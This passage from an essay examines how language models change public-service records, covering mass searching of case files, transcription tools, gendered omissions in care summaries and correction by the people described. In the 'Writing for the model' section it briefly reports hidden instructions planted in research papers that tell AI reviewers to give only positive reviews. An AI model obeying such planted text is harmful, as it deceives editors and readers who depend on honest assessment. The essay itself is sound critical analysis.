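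People in more recent archives may have more to fear. Suppose a caseworker wrote in 2014 that a mother's boyfriend cooked dinner during a visit, as a sign that the home was settled, and the note is in one of 100,000 files. An investigator who spent half an hour on each file would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 working years, to read them all, so she would need a reason to open any particular one. A benefits office with a language model can search every file for undeclared partners in a few days. The US Supreme Court recognised a similar protection in 1989, when it held that people have a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of scattered records, even if each one is public.

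Kommers and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use automated reading to police what people think. They argue that political solutions will first need the technology to support them. But a government that acquires the technology can use it whether or not the safeguards follow.

Agencies can also use language models to help the people in their records. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a Canadian child welfare agency that worried it was staying involved with some families for too long. The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 to find notes about each family's progress towards agreed goals, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The model could help staff notice gaps in their work, but it failed where tracking a case required social-work judgement, which was where staff most wanted help.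 For example, a model might find that a father attended six classes but be unable to tell whether his children are still afraid of him.

### Categories that people cannot see

In Britain, 85 local authorities use AI transcription tools in social care, according to CARE (2026), a Christian charity reporting on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) explains that the tools record a meeting and summarise it, often into a standardised template. Even when a person speaks freely, the record of what they said may therefore follow a standard form. Some social workers have reported that the tools wrongly added warnings of suicidal thoughts to people's records.

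Missing information is harder to notice than a false warning. A woman who fills in a form can see that it has no space to say she also looks after her sick husband. If she tells a social worker instead and the software leaves this out of its summary, she has to read the summary and notice the omission.

Some patterns of omission appear only when someone compares many summaries. The London School of Economics researcher Sam Rickman had models summarise the care notes of 617 people, then swapped the person's gender in the notes and ran them again. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* reports that words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared more often in summaries about men, while the models more often omitted or played down the same needs in women. A woman could not have found this pattern by reading her own file. Google's Gemma showed the largest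 gap and Meta's Llama 3 showed none, so councils could avoid much of the problem by testing models before buying them, but it is unclear which models councils use.

A model trained on local records can also reproduce their flaws. When Tao and colleagues trained a version of PreA on recordings of real consultations in rural and city clinics, it copied the doctors' shortcuts. In 30 percent of simulated cases, it failed to offer a diagnosis when one was needed. Even simple software can process text in ways that citizens would not guess. The Russian agency's system discards common words, including the words for "not", before it classifies a letter.

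A log of everything the system did may not be enough for a claimant to contest a decision. *The Khipu Problem* (Tallam, 2026) compares such logs to khipus, the knotted cords of the Incas, which still exist although the institutions that read them are gone. To review a refusal, an official would need to know which documents the system used, which it had but ignored, and which it could not access. Without this information, the claimant may receive thousands of pages and still not know what to dispute.

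### Writing for the model

People may also start to write in whatever way they think a model prefers, and there is some evidence that they already do. The paid caption writers wrote differently for ChatGPT than for a human, and some job applicants use keywords to please AI interviewers. In July 2025, Nikkei reported finding 17 draft research papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, some telling them to give only positive reviews. Moon and colleagues cite research in which child welfare workers changed what they entered into a predictive tool because they did not trust its results.

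Agre saw that people who know which inputs a system responds to will use those inputs as commands, and this is still true when the input is free text. The incentive depends on what is at stake. Someone competing for a flat or a grant has reason to tailor what they tell a chatbot, but a patient has little, because she usually wants her doctor to understand her. None of the evidence above concerns patients or benefit claimants, so we don't know how common this will become among them.

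People already tailor what they write to human assessors. Advice charities help disabled claimants describe their lives in the terms of the official criteria, which are public. If a model does the assessing, claimants may have only rumours about which phrases work, and those with good advisers will hear the useful rumours first. Even if a conversation replaces the form, claimants could still have to fit their answers to set requirements, which they would now have to guess.

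### Local processing, deletion and correction

Running the model on an institution's own computers keeps records away from outside companies. Moon and colleagues did this with the child welfare notes, and the Russian agency runs its classifier in a government data centre. So local processing works in practice, at least with smaller models. But it doesn't stop the institution from searching its own files for a new purpose.

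Deleting recordings and transcripts would limit later searches, but it can also destroy the evidence that a summary is wrong. If a council deletes the recording on the day of the visit, the woman whose caring duties are missing from the summary has only her memory as evidence. The council could instead delete it after she has checked the summary and the time for an appeal has passed. Sorin and Klang want clinics to tell patients how long they keep recordings and who can read them, and to get separate consent before using identifiable information to train models.

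Most services currently rely on staff to check the model's work. In an experiment described in slides published by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, 1,127 carers each considered one of three scenarios. They were fairly happy with AI notes that a social worker had checked, and strongly disliked notes that nobody had checked. The experiment measured what people find acceptable, so it doesn't show how many mistakes a social worker would catch.

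The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities for its report. According to the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, they accepted full responsibility for the output of AI transcription tools but differed widely in how reliable they considered them. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that councils' own evaluations concentrated on efficiency. Efficiency is a poor measure of checking, because a careful check reduces the time saved. When the Russian agency tested its system with 100 letters arriving at once, the average handling time rose from 10.25 minutes to 18.6 because the letters had to wait for five human reviewers. A manager who wanted to shorten the queue would be tempted to drop the human check.

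The person a record describes is the most likely to notice that something is missing. Sorin and Klang propose that patients read or hear the summary in their own language and correct individual details aloud. The doctor would get the corrected version and could trace any unclear phrase back to what the patient said. A patient with an urgent symptom would reach staff without finishing the interview or approving anything.

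Patients might well find mistakes. When Sigall Bell and colleagues surveyed American patients who had read their doctors' notes, about a fifth reported an error, and about two-fifths of those considered it serious. But nobody has yet shown that patients' corrections make AI intake more accurate, and people who tested another medical chatbot, P&P Care, had trouble correcting its errors. Many patients may also approve a summary as automatically as they click "I agree". Sorin and Klang suggest a fair test, in which researchers ask patients beforehand what they want to discuss, withhold the answers from the chatbot, and count how many of the main concerns the summary omits or gets wrong.

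Some people will still prefer a form because they want to know exactly what they have disclosed. A mother who ticks a box for two children tells the office only that she has two children. In a long conversation with a friendly chatbot, she may mention that one of them is in trouble at school, and that will stay in the transcript. An office that introduces a chatbot should therefore keep the form as a fallback.
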